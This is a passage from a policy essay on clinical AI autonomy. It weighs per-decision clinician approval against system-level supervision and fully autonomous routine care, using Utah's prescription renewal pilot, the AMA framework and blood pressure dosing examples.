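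Weak evaluation was another reason to require clinician approval. Participants said the field had not settled which measurements matter, and one warned that removing the human would require serious testing that nobody had yet done. The head of one healthcare AI startup described relying on a small group of physicians to test each change before release. The researchers concluded that relying on people both to evaluate the system and to catch its mistakes limits how much autonomy the system can have. A system that always works with a reviewer also produces little evidence of how it would perform alone.

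The tools could still be useful under supervision. One participant described software that helps program deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain. The software cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

The interviews show why people limit autonomy, but not whether the limits prevent harm. Most participants worked at academic centres, technology companies or research institutions. Frontline clinicians with little experience of AI were underrepresented, as were patients, hospital administrators and regulators. Some answers were also too sweeping. One participant knew of no system that made a clinical judgment by itself, although the FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin-dosing tool, that same year. Another thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary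 care, where follow-up visits allow correction, but not in an emergency room. That is a reason to vary supervision by setting rather than require approval of every clinical action.

### What a clinician's approval is supposed to add

The advantage doctors mention most is context. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may know that the patient's report of "no side effects" means very little. But that knowledge comes from treating the patient, and a medical licence doesn't provide it. Doctronic's chatbot escalates cases to doctors at the company's own telehealth service, who have probably never met the patient and may know no more about them than the chatbot does.

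A prescription renewal is also a chance to notice something unrelated to the drug. The gastroenterologist Kirsch (2014) gives the example of a patient, last seen two years ago, who asks for more heartburn medicine but actually has angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Kirsch would also want to know whether the patient was due for colon cancer screening. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello likewise warned that replacing visits with automatic renewals loses an opportunity for preventive care, but thought the pilot deserved serious analysis. How much is lost depends on what the AI replaces, because Kirsch was defending an office visit, and a doctor who approves a request from an inbox has already given up most of that opportunity.

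Accountability is a separate argument, because it would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. A licensing board can investigate doctors, restrict their practice or take away their licences. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that backed the Utah board, pointed out that no software holds a medical licence or takes on professional duties. It wants every prescription to remain attributable to a clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. But National Nurses United warns that nurses could put their licences at risk over a model's errors while hospitals and vendors refuse liability. Requiring a signature identifies someone to hold responsible, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to refuse.

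Patients may also object to software making decisions about them without their knowledge. Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, said that patients often do not realise AI is involved in decisions about their care and have not consented to it. This objection applies to hospital tools that work in the background, but hardly to Utah, where patients choose to visit a website, talk to a chatbot and can ask for a physician. Telling patients about the AI would meet part of the objection without anyone approving each action, and the AMA asks for both disclosure and physician involvement in its policy. Aaron has the broader concern that companies could damage public trust and provoke a backlash against medical AI in general if they move faster than the evidence.

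One argument for clinician approval is that a small error rate harms many people when a system handles enough cases. Doctronic said in January that its AI matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. If every mismatch were an AI error, 10,000 prescription renewals would include about 80 errors. Some mismatches will be harmless, and in others the doctor will be wrong. Doctors also make mistakes across millions of renewals, so volume alone is not a reason to prefer them. But software can repeat one mistake for every patient with the same unusual feature, whereas one doctor's bad habit mostly affects that doctor's patients.

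### Hurried approvals and missed doses

Critics reply that approval in a busy clinic can become a formality, and the American Medical Association's (AMA) own figures support them. According to its 2025 advice, *Are yearly visits needed for renewing non-controlled medication prescriptions?*, primary care physicians receive 10 to 25 refill requests a day and spend about 30 minutes on them, or one to three minutes each. The advice includes the example of a patient on lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, whose last visit and laboratory tests were 14 months ago. The doctor renews the drug for another 24 months, orders tests and asks the patient to book a follow-up. The AMA recommends renewing the drug first so that the patient doesn't run out.

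That example is hard to reconcile with the Utah board's claim that every refill requires reassessment. A defender could answer that the doctor did make a clinical judgment, by noticing that the tests were overdue and deciding that this patient could safely wait for them. Even so, software is well suited to a judgment that takes a minute or two and uses information already in the chart.

Public Citizen accepts that supervision can decline into rubber-stamping. To fix this, it asks medical boards to require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output, so that nobody can assume oversight exists just because a doctor's name is attached. The American College of Physicians cites automation bias as a reason to keep AI in a supporting role, but a clinician prone to that bias is also a poor safeguard. Experiments covered later test how well reviewers do.

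A more radical objection is that the clinician's involvement may make care worse. Medical Economics raised this possibility in August 2026 for tasks at which AI alone has become reliably better than physicians alone. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports Whyte's reply to a similar argument, which was that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. That may well be true of a consultation about chest pain, but it is less persuasive for renewing a statin, unless the renewal involves the wider reassessment that the Utah board described.

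Waiting for approval can also hurt people. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets on a Friday may go without them until someone opens the inbox on Monday. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Nolan that its renewals almost always take less than 30 minutes. The American College of Physicians acknowledges that interrupting treatment can cause serious harm, and the AMA proposes longer prescriptions where state law allows. These reduce gaps in treatment but also mean fewer reassessments. Public Citizen replies that staff shortages, though serious, cannot justify weakening safeguards, but this does little to help a patient who has no doctor to ask.

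Supporters of the pilot also question the doctors' motives. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told the Associated Press that the opposition comes mainly from economic fears. The Next Web (2026) conceded that physician groups are sometimes self-interested, but considered the concern about safeguards separate from their interests. Events in Utah support that judgment, since several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list of drugs eligible for renewal in response to safety concerns.

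### What this view predicts

If it takes a clinician to tell which cases are not routine, doctors who check AI-approved renewals should find some that are unsafe. The useful cases to study are those the AI did not escalate, which made up 72% of the total in early Utah data reported by TechTarget. The American College of Physicians notes that reviewers rejected some of these renewals or asked for more information. Researchers would need to know how many of those interventions prevented harm and how many reflected a difference in style. They would also need to add known errors to the queue, because the agreement rate would be 100% whether the AI was always right or the reviewer simply approved everything.

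Agreement between the AI and the doctor cannot reveal a problem that both missed, so the view also needs testing against patient outcomes. If the view is right, people whose renewals no clinician reviewed will have more missed interactions, overdue blood tests and drug-related hospital admissions than similar people whose doctors renewed their prescriptions as usual. A fair comparison would count the harm to patients in either group who ran out of medication. It would also follow both groups long enough to see whether doctors diagnosed conditions such as Kirsch's disguised angina later in the group with automatic renewals than in the other.

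## The case for supervising the system instead of each decision

Some clinicians and informatics leaders would let an AI act on routine cases without a clinician signing off on each one. The hospital would grant permission one task at a time, once the AI had shown good results on that task, and withdraw it if the results got worse. Staff would set the limits in advance, handle the cases the AI escalates and monitor patient outcomes across the whole programme.

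The best argument for supervising the system is that some faults can't be seen in a single case. Suppose a dosing tool is too slow to raise doses for patients whose blood pressure cuffs miss some readings. Each decision looks sensibly cautious, so a nurse could sign hundreds of them without noticing that these patients' blood pressure stays above target for months. Someone comparing results across the programme would be much more likely to notice. Signing expected dose changes also leaves clinicians less time for patients who need their attention, such as one who has reported fainting.

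### The AMA's four questions

On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". This is a change of emphasis for the AMA, whose standing policy calls for a physician in the loop "with few exceptions". TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes a similar position from an earlier framework by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society, which said the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

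The October framework binds nobody. It consists of four questions for providers to answer about an AI agent.

The question about function covers the AI's task, its intended use, the patients and the setting. A committee could assess an answer such as "changes the dose of one drug by one step, for adults already taking it, in a home monitoring programme with nurse cover", but "manages blood pressure" would be too vague.

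The AMA wants providers to examine a tool's performance, safety, clinical benefit, fit with the local population and uncertainty, and to do so more rigorously where failure would do more harm. A tool can perform well without benefiting patients. For example, it might follow the protocol perfectly while their blood pressure stays high because they aren't taking their tablets.

In Kallur's summary of authority and oversight, providers define what the AI may do and what "human or institutional oversight" it needs. The word "institutional" allows for a committee to monitor results instead of having a doctor sign each order.

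The AMA assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a vendor that changed a model without telling the hospital should carry more blame than the nurse on duty. The AMA published a fuller breakdown of these responsibilities on 29 October, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

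The AMA recommends revisiting the answers on evidence and authority often, but the hospital still has to decide how much evidence justifies a given level of authority. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* identifies this as a general gap in existing frameworks, which do not clearly define how oversight should change as autonomy grows.

### A scope of practice for a dosing tool

A scope of practice sets out what a health professional may do. Liu and Liu, whose paper supplied the A0 to A4 levels, propose an automation scope of practice, which sets out what an AI may do and under what conditions.

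*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how an institution can decide how much supervision each task needs. The institution divides the workflow into separate tasks and gives each a provisional tier, based on clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, time pressure and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. It then looks for reasons to require closer review, such as severe or irreversible harm, conflicting information or unequal effects on different groups. Finally, it decides who may act on the output, who supervises and when a case needs a second opinion. The strictest tier covers tasks that the institution may not delegate.

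The table gives example figures for a tool that would change doses at A3, without a signature. A real clinic's doctors and pharmacists would set their own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Adjust the dose of one blood pressure drug that a clinician has already prescribed |
| Permitted drugs | Amlodipine (2.5, 5 or 10 mg a day) or lisinopril (10, 20 or 40 mg a day) |
| Dose steps | One step up, at least four weeks after the last change, or one step back down |
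| Readings needed | At least 12 in the past seven days |
| Condition for an increase | Average above 130 over 80, with no upper reading below 110 |
| Blood tests | For lisinopril, recent normal potassium and kidney results, repeated within two weeks of each increase |
| Excluded patients | Anyone who is pregnant or planning pregnancy, is over 80, has kidney disease or heart failure, or has recently fallen or fainted |
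| Stop conditions | An upper reading below 100 or above 180, dizziness, fainting, facial swelling, an abnormal blood test or a reply the AI cannot interpret |
| Action on stopping | Make no further change and alert a clinician at once, with emergency advice to the patient where the protocol requires it |
| Expiry | Six months after approval, or at any change to the model |

If the patient with readings around 150 over 95 were taking 2.5 mg of amlodipine, the dose would rise to 5 mg without anyone signing off. But if the patient had mentioned a fall last week, the case would go to a clinician.

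Writing the entry also helps the committee notice what it has forgotten. This table doesn't require the AI to ask about ibuprofen, which can harm some patients' kidneys. A doctor on the committee ought to spot that, and adding one question would then protect every patient in the programme.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes a similar division for kidney care, with separate thresholds for what an agent may do automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the agent must escalate. The automatic tasks include watching laboratory values and identifying missing tests, so the proposal is considerably more cautious than the table above.

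### Why anyone should believe the tool is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. Liu and Liu's autonomy safety case links the authority a hospital wants to give an AI to evidence from its deployment there, and records the remaining risks.

For the dosing tool, the main claim might be that patients within the scope are at least as safe as they would be if a doctor made each change. The hospital would have to support several smaller claims:

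- The tool follows the protocol. Analysts run it on a year of past readings, and two pharmacists judge each disagreement without knowing which dose came from the tool.
- It recognises excluded patients. Testers include charts where the fall or the kidney disease appears only in a free-text note.
- A clinician answers its escalations. The hospital measures response times for a month, including nights and weekends.
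- Patients do not come to more harm. For several months the tool works at A2, where clinicians sign each order, and the hospital counts falls, very low readings and abnormal potassium results. It then allows A3 for a small group and counts them again.

The remaining risks might include a patient never mentioning that they take ibuprofen, or a spouse using the patient's blood pressure cuff. The hospital has to decide whether it can accept these risks.

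The last claim is the hardest to establish. At A2, clinicians sign every order and may correct errors that would have hurt someone, so the results could make the tool look safer than it is. Analysts should therefore study the corrections as well as the outcomes. The people who write a safety case often want the tool approved, so someone with no stake in the approval should look for flaws in the case.

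*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* adds that a change in the patient can make an unchanged AI unsuitable. Someone who develops kidney disease in the fourth month, for example, should leave the tool's scope that day. The paper also calls for a record of unfinished obligations and who is responsible for them, to be kept through software updates and staff changes. If the AI raises a lisinopril dose and a new version replaces it the next morning, somebody still has to make sure the potassium test happens.

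### What UC San Diego has delegated

Healthmonix's *Beneath the waterline* sets out Karandeep Singh's three generations of clinical AI, which describe this move from checking decisions to governing a system. The human is in the loop in the first generation and on the loop in the second. In the third, which Singh calls agentic, people set the guardrails and govern the system without reviewing each transaction. Humans still supervise the system in this generation, unlike at Level 4 of the prescribing ladder, which is unsupervised.

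In December 2025, UC San Diego began using AI to phone patients and prepare them for a colonoscopy, and by May 2026 the AI had completed more than 4,000 calls. The share of patients who did not turn up fell from between 10% and 15% to about 6%. The service had a net promoter score of 84, meaning the percentage of respondents who would strongly recommend it exceeded the percentage of unenthusiastic ones by 84 points.

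These results are encouraging for a low-risk task, though they come second-hand from a vendor's account of a conference. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the calls from the effects of anything else that changed. Attendance and satisfaction do not measure whether the AI gave the right instructions to patients on insulin or blood thinners, who could be seriously harmed by wrong ones.

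The testing before launch may be the more useful precedent. UC San Diego made over 500 test calls, analysed how the system could fail and had nurses try to provoke mistakes. Random test calls alone would not have been enough, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 calls has only about a 39% chance of appearing in 500. The same fault would occur about four times, on average, in the first 4,000 real calls. Having nurses deliberately look for faults improves the odds of finding them before launch, and monitoring afterwards has to catch much of the rest.

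Healthmonix's other examples at the agentic end are less clear. Lumeris, a company that supports medical groups, has an agent that starts a series of follow-up tasks when it receives notice of a patient's discharge. An early refill pilot by Doctronic reached 97% agreement with physicians, but measuring that agreement required physicians to check individual cases.

Singh also argues in *NEJM AI*, according to Healthmonix, that rules written for products a hospital buys work badly for general-purpose AI, whose potential harm depends on how each clinician uses it. Two-thirds of physicians now use AI daily, mostly through personal accounts. A hospital cannot enforce a scope of practice for a chatbot on a doctor's own phone, and UC San Diego's careful testing doesn't cover tools the hospital doesn't know about.

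### When the supervisor is not really watching

A human on the loop may supervise in name only, for example when alerts go to a shared inbox and everyone assumes someone else is reading them. Rob Price, co-founder of an AI agent company, told a London conference that people supervising AI lose focus, skip alerts and rubber-stamp outputs. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports both his remark and the lawyer Sarah Murphy's reply that organisations need an arrangement that doesn't rely on people trying harder.

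Price's complaint applies equally to a clinician who must approve each case. But an inattentive reviewer who supervises the system is more dangerous, because the system changes the dose even if nobody checks.

A hospital can make supervision easier to test by naming the person responsible for each shift, setting a time limit for answering escalations and measuring how often staff meet it. It also needs to check whether staff can handle the workload. In a programme the size of NYU's, a dosing tool that escalated 5% of the 4,500 patients each week would produce 225 cases. At ten minutes each, these would take 37.5 hours, roughly one nurse's working week. If a faulty update doubled the escalations, the hospital would need a second nurse immediately. If nobody answered in time, the tool should leave the dose unchanged and try another clinician, since waiting is usually safe for a patient with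 a moderately high reading but not for one who feels faint.

These tasks reduce the savings from delegation. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected AI to take over some coordination, but they also expected to have to monitor it. One nurse welcomed the relief from organisational work but still wanted to know what the system had done. A hospital will overestimate its savings if it counts the signatures it no longer needs without subtracting the time staff spend monitoring.

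Attention can also go to the wrong tools. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that risk does not rise steadily with autonomy, citing an agent that requests insurers' approval for treatment. A hospital may classify this work as administrative, but the agent interprets clinical data and submits its conclusion without a clinician reviewing the case, and a mistake could delay treatment.

### How far an AI resembles a trainee doctor

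The comparison between AI and medical residents, which came up at the PHTI workshop, is appealing. Teaching hospitals grant independence one activity at a time, so a resident may adjust blood pressure drugs alone but still need a senior doctor present for an unfamiliar procedure. Medical educators call these activities entrustable professional activities. Supervisors decide whether to trust a resident by watching them work as well as by reading their exam results, and a senior doctor stays on call afterwards. Hospitals would do well to supervise a dosing tool the same way.

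Abu Dhabi's health regulator has adopted part of this approach. Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that the regulator's October framework assesses an AI's competence in the specific clinical activities it would perform and requires stronger evidence for a wider scope. Physician oversight is still mandatory at every level.

Software differs from a resident who has earned independence because a vendor can replace the model behind a dosing tool overnight, and the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* notes that performance can also drift as patients, equipment and workflows change. A hospital should therefore give permission to a particular version in a particular workflow, and reassess the tool before extending that permission to a new version.

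A fault in a shared model also reaches far more patients than one resident's bad habit. If 100 clinics with a total of 40,000 patients use a model that overlooks a drug interaction, and 1% of those patients take the interacting drugs, the fault could reach 400 people. But one correction can repair the tool in every clinic, which is much faster than retraining 100 residents. The potential reach of a fault is a strong reason to extend a tool gradually, so that its faults are found while few patients are exposed.

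Supervisors also assume that a resident who does difficult tasks well can do easy ones, which is unsafe to assume of AI. A resident who manages complicated heart failure well can almost certainly read a potassium result, but a language model may do the first and still fail at the second, so the hospital has to test both.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* objects that examinations, simulated patients and performance dashboards measure what an AI can do, but cannot establish whether anyone can hold it accountable as they would a physician. It therefore proposes ethical red lines, which reserve some decisions for humans however well the AI performs. This conflicts with the idea that an AI can always earn authority. The objection seems strongest for deciding whether to continue life support, where patients and families may want a person to answer to them. It is weaker for raising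 the dose of amlodipine from 2.5 to 5 mg, provided that named people are accountable for the programme.

### How an AI loses permission

Staged schemes have plenty of rules for giving AI more autonomy. Utah's pilot relaxes review in phases, and the federal agency that runs Medicare also wants to begin with low-risk uses, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). Sceptics suspect that autonomy will only ever increase. The newsletter AI Health Pulse's *When the software stops asking* warns that a slow drift towards autonomy is rarely something anyone really decides on. Each extension looks small compared with the last, and the staff who used to do the work move to other jobs.

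This objection is serious, and good intentions are not enough to meet it. Utah has at least shown that permissions can be reduced, by removing several drugs from its renewal list after safety concerns. The best protection is to agree before launch, while nobody yet depends on the tool, on the conditions for reducing its permissions.

Liu and Liu propose three responses when the conditions that support an AI's authority fail: withholding an action, downgrading the AI or suspending it. In the blood pressure programme, the tool would withhold a dose change if the latest potassium result was missing, but continue its other work. The hospital would downgrade the tool to A2, with clinicians again signing each order, if very low readings became more common than the safety case allowed or if the clinic lost its weekend nurse. It would suspend the tool after a serious injury that the tool might have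 caused, or after discovering a fault that could affect an unknown number of patients.

Updates need their own rule. *AI liability* recommends scheduled revalidation, plus mandatory revalidation after any material update or change in workflow. In the United States, FDA guidance finalised in August 2025 lets manufacturers plan some modifications in advance, including how they will test and monitor them. A hospital could still keep the new version at A2 until it had passed the local tests. *AI liability* would go further and keep a clinician as the final decision-maker for all diagnosis and treatment, so its rules for updates do not amount to support for A3.

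An expiry date would help with drift. If permission lapsed after six months, the committee would have to make and defend a decision to continue at A3. For renewal, it should see the same kind of evidence that it required at the start.

The hospital also has to be able to downgrade the tool in practice. If the tool makes 300 dose changes a week, a downgrade would leave clinicians with 300 orders to review each week, which they no longer have time to do. The hospital could limit the downgrade to the affected drug or clinic, but it would still need some spare capacity. It could test that capacity by returning the tool to A2 for one week each year. This would also keep clinicians in practice, and their corrections would give the committee new evidence for deciding whether to renew the permission.

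## The case for running routine care without a clinician

Devin Mann and Paul Testa, who lead digital health and informatics at NYU Langone, think some routine tasks should not need a clinician. Mann predicts that within five years humans will no longer adjust doses in NYU's blood pressure programme. Testa agrees, and told MedCity News in February 2026 that "there's no reason to" keep a human doing it. They make a similar case for diabetic eye screening, which a later section examines.

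Testa complained mainly about waiting. Reaching a target blood pressure can take six to nine months because doses change in small steps and each step needs another contact with a clinician. The steps follow established guidelines and rely on objective home readings, so Testa thinks AI could review the data, choose the next dose and follow up with the patient. If the patient with readings around 150 over 95 needed three increases, four weeks apart, the drugs would need about 12 weeks to work. If that patient took six to nine months to reach the target, the other three to six months would be spent waiting for somebody to act.

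Mann was more concerned about staff shortages. Guidelines call for far more lifestyle counselling than health systems can provide, and Mann said these systems would never hire 50,000 dietitians, because those dietitians do not exist and insurers would barely pay for them. In Mann's view, AI would mostly fill jobs that nobody holds. Clinicians could then spend more time on patient education, shared decisions and unusual cases.

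If unusual cases still reach a clinician, this arrangement is closer to Level 3 on the prescribing ladder than to Level 4, although MedCity News describes it as having no human oversight. It differs from the previous section's proposal mainly because the hospital there had to justify giving the AI permission, while Testa asks what reason is left for keeping the human.

### The argument as a set of premises

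Mann and Testa did not set out their argument formally, and it depends on some claims that they left unsaid. In full, it needs something like these eight premises:

1. Guidelines set out how to adjust blood pressure drugs, and home readings supply the data that the guidelines need. (A fact about medicine.)
2. Patients wait months to reach their target, largely because each change needs a clinician. (A fact about current care.)
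3. The staff to deliver guideline care do not exist, and health systems will not be able to hire them. (A fact about the present and a forecast.)
4. Within about five years, AI will choose doses safely. (A forecast.)
5. The AI will also recognise the cases that need a person. (A forecast.)
6. A clinician's approval of each change adds too little safety to justify the wait. (Partly a factual claim and partly a value judgment.)
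7. Regulators will allow the arrangement, and somebody will pay for it and answer for any harm. (A forecast.)
8. Health systems should run care without a clinician if it leaves patients better off than the care they get now. (A value judgment.)

The factual premises are mostly sound, with some gaps. *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension*, a review, attributes long periods of undertreatment to infrequent follow-up, scarce resources and clinical inertia (the failure to change a treatment that isn't working). That supports Testa's account of the delay. But cuff readings don't show whether a patient feels faint on standing or stopped taking the tablets last week. Approval also doesn't explain all of the delay. Many of NYU's patients never sent a reading, and an AI that adjusts doses can't help them.

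The staffing premise needs to be judged separately for counselling, which dietitians give, and for blood pressure drugs, which nurses, pharmacists and doctors handle. A severe shortage of dietitians is a good reason to let AI talk to patients about salt, but it doesn't show that a clinic lacks the people to approve a dose.

### Comparing AI with the care people get now

The eighth premise comes from the workshop PHTI held in Washington in November 2025. Participants felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care patients actually receive, since only about half of patients get the care that guidelines recommend. They wanted each locality or patient group to have its own baseline. They also compared clinical AI with self-driving cars, which people expect to be nearly perfect rather than just safer than human drivers.

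Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, 250 of whom have it under control. A dosing tool raises that number to 400 without causing more harm. An excellent clinic might reach 700, but unless patients can get that level of care, rejecting the tool for falling short of it would leave 150 more of them with uncontrolled blood pressure.

Participants disagreed about how much evidence a tool should need. Models change so quickly that it may be impossible to run a randomised trial of every version. A well-funded academic hospital might expect local validation and proof that a tool is no worse than current care, while a poorer health system might accept less because its patients have worse alternatives. Some participants worried that high standards would slow innovation and raise costs. But without an agreed minimum, buyers would have little reason to trust any product.

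They agreed even less about how closely clinicians should oversee AI's clinical reasoning, though most accepted AI for collecting structured data, educating patients and checking medication lists. One participant noted that some patients will want to talk to their clinician before their medication changes, while others trust the health system so little that they may prefer the AI.

PHTI supports the move to Levels 3 and 4 partly with randomised trials of Level 1 and 2 tools. Clinicians remained responsible for treatment decisions in those trials, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when no clinician approves the dose. Developers, insurers and investment firms attended the workshop, and many of them could profit from wider use of AI. The workshop's confidentiality rule prevents outsiders from checking whether the participants who wanted lower standards of evidence were the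 ones selling the products.

### Low-risk patients or patients in greatest need

The participants also disagreed about which patients should get autonomous AI first. Patients with uncomplicated high blood pressure are less likely to be harmed, and mistakes in their treatment are easier to correct, but many of them would do reasonably well without it. Sicker patients have more to gain, and treating them better could save more money, but they also face greater danger, so using AI to treat them requires stronger evidence.

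Cautious limits can exclude patients who need care. The sample scope of practice in the previous section excludes patients who are over 80 or have kidney disease or heart failure, and some of them badly need better blood pressure control. PHTI's summary recommends that tools tested on low-risk patients move quickly to high-risk ones, though views differed in the discussion it describes, so the recommendation is firmer than the discussion was.

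Some participants suggested starting wherever AI would improve most on current care, regardless of medical complexity. This resolves part of the dispute, because need and medical risk are separate. A 45-year-old with no other illness who lives hours from the nearest doctor has great need and fairly low risk. That person seems a better first patient than an 85-year-old with heart failure or someone who already sees a good doctor every month.

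Someone still has to respond when the AI escalates that patient's case, so a remote clinic with no doctor would need an agreement with clinicians elsewhere before it started using the tool.

### Intermountain and the retiring workforce

Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of Intermountain Health, made the workforce argument in October 2026, when Utah announced agreements to test AI with Intermountain and University of Utah Health. He forecast that up to 40% of today's healthcare providers will have retired by 2035 and said training has not expanded quickly enough to replace them, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*.

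Some of those retirements are ordinary turnover. If clinicians worked for 35 years and retired at a steady rate, about a quarter would retire in the nine years to 2035. A figure of 40% would suggest an unusually old workforce, but it doesn't account for how many new clinicians qualify, which also affects the size of the shortage.

In an earlier *Becker's Hospital Review* interview, "Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind," Liljenquist said that models in which only a doctor can titrate blood pressure drugs, or patients need a yearly visit to renew a prescription, "are breaking". University of Utah Health faces the same shortage, but its chief innovation officer, Jim Hotaling, said at the October announcement that AI could improve care with critical evaluation and a human in the loop. The shortage is a reason to use AI, but it doesn't establish how much supervision the AI needs.

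Intermountain has several interests in the answer. It employs about 4,600 physicians and advanced practice providers and owns a health insurer, according to Layer Health, an AI company it has invested in. Liljenquist told Becker's that AI could extend care at very low cost, and warned that a startup might otherwise take patients from established systems. Owning an insurer may also align Intermountain's interests with its patients', since the insurer saves money when better blood pressure control prevents a stroke.

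### What developers and investors argue

Companies that sell clinical AI tend to argue that requiring a clinician is part of why care is hard to get. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of Doctronic, told *Managed Healthcare Executive* that missed prescription renewals are thought to account for about 30% of the cost of patients not taking their drugs ("Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate", 2026). That cost exceeds $100 billion a year in the United States, so missed renewals would account for at least $30 billion. He said the problem most affects poor, rural and older people. Doctronic also hopes to go beyond renewals and prescribe for conditions such as strep throat.

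After waiting weeks for a dermatologist, Martin Varsavsky founded Certuma, which is building a chatbot to diagnose and prescribe independently. *The Spokesman-Review*'s "Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine" reports that the technology investor Joe Lonsdale is a main funder of Certuma and backs the Cicero Institute, which is pushing a bill to let states create pilots like Utah's. Doctronic raised $65 million in a year.

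Hospitals can also be developers. Cleveland Clinic (2025) has built a tool that helps clinicians choose blood pressure drugs and is looking for commercial partners for it. One of the tool's inventors, Thomas Mroz, expects the management of chronic disease to become "increasingly automated".

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, goes further. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably make care worse. Its authors include Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, notes that Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company.

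Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99.9% of them right, leaving 10 errors. A doctor reviewing the decisions catches eight of these errors but wrongly overrules one in every 200 correct decisions, which adds about 50. The total rises from 10 errors to about 52, so the patients would have been better off without the review. If the AI were right only 95% of the time, the same doctor would reduce the total from 500 errors to about 148. The case for removing the doctor therefore depends on how accurate the AI is at the particular task and how often doctors wrongly overrule it. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, although one missed drug interaction could matter more than 50 needlessly cautious doses.

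The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the evidence came from simulated cases, and Emanuel agrees that too few studies have taken place in real clinics. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that better performance on a measurable step may not help patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians still made the decisions in that trial, so it does not test AI working alone, but the result is a good reason to measure patients' health as well as the quality of the AI's answers.

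### The federal push

Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, made the access argument at a conference in March 2026, saying AI agents could expand care in rural and other underserved areas (*Fierce Healthcare*, "At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption," 2026). His agency was discussing how to bring agents to every beneficiary by the end of the year. The agency pays for beneficiaries' care, so it has a financial interest in cheaper ways to provide it.

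In September 2026, Jewett reported in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that people inside the health department worried about the speed of change, the thin evidence of safety and effectiveness, and the influence of Silicon Valley investors, especially Vinod Khosla. The department replied that its approach was responsible and grounded in evidence, according to a Chinese-language account of the same events, *美國醫療加速引入AI 安全成效疑慮升溫* (星島日報, 2026). Oz told Semafor in *Dr. Oz says AI in health care is a workforce upgrade* that he worries somebody could manipulate an AI so that its advice no longer served the patient.

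The companies have unusually good access to the officials who will make the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor a summit that autumn at which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promoted medical AI. Boston 25 News' *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* reports that sponsors paid up to $300,000 and that many got speaking slots on panels, some alongside senior officials.

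That same week, the consultancy McKinsey claimed that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI*). Even if the estimate is right, it describes only what AI can do.

### When a low baseline excuses poor care

When a health system understaffs its clinics, almost any AI looks good by comparison, so people with the least access to doctors could end up with the least proven tools. Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota whose comments appear in the AI Incident Database, raised concerns about testing unproven technology on people who are already underserved. Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, welcomes anything that keeps patients on their medication but would be less pleased if AI became the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme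 for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients kept their doctors.

PHTI's participants offered a partial answer: they wanted minimum safety standards as well as comparisons with current care. One asked what the equivalent of a seatbelt would be. Under such standards, a tool that often caused dangerously low blood pressure would fail however poor the care at the local clinic was.

A tool can meet a safety floor and still be worse than the alternatives, so the hospital should also compare it with the best care it could buy for the same money. If an AI would bring 400 of those 1,000 patients under control and a pharmacist could bring 450 under control for the same price, the hospital should choose the pharmacist, even though the AI would beat current care.

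### Other ways to fill the gap

Training or hiring more clinicians may be the right response to a shortage. Iowa, which ranks 44th among the states for its ratio of patients to physicians, agreed in 2025 to fund hundreds of new medical residencies. Insurers could also pay more for dietitians' work, since low payment is part of the reason nobody hires the dietitians in Mann's example. Higher payment would probably add some dietitians, though not 50,000 quickly.

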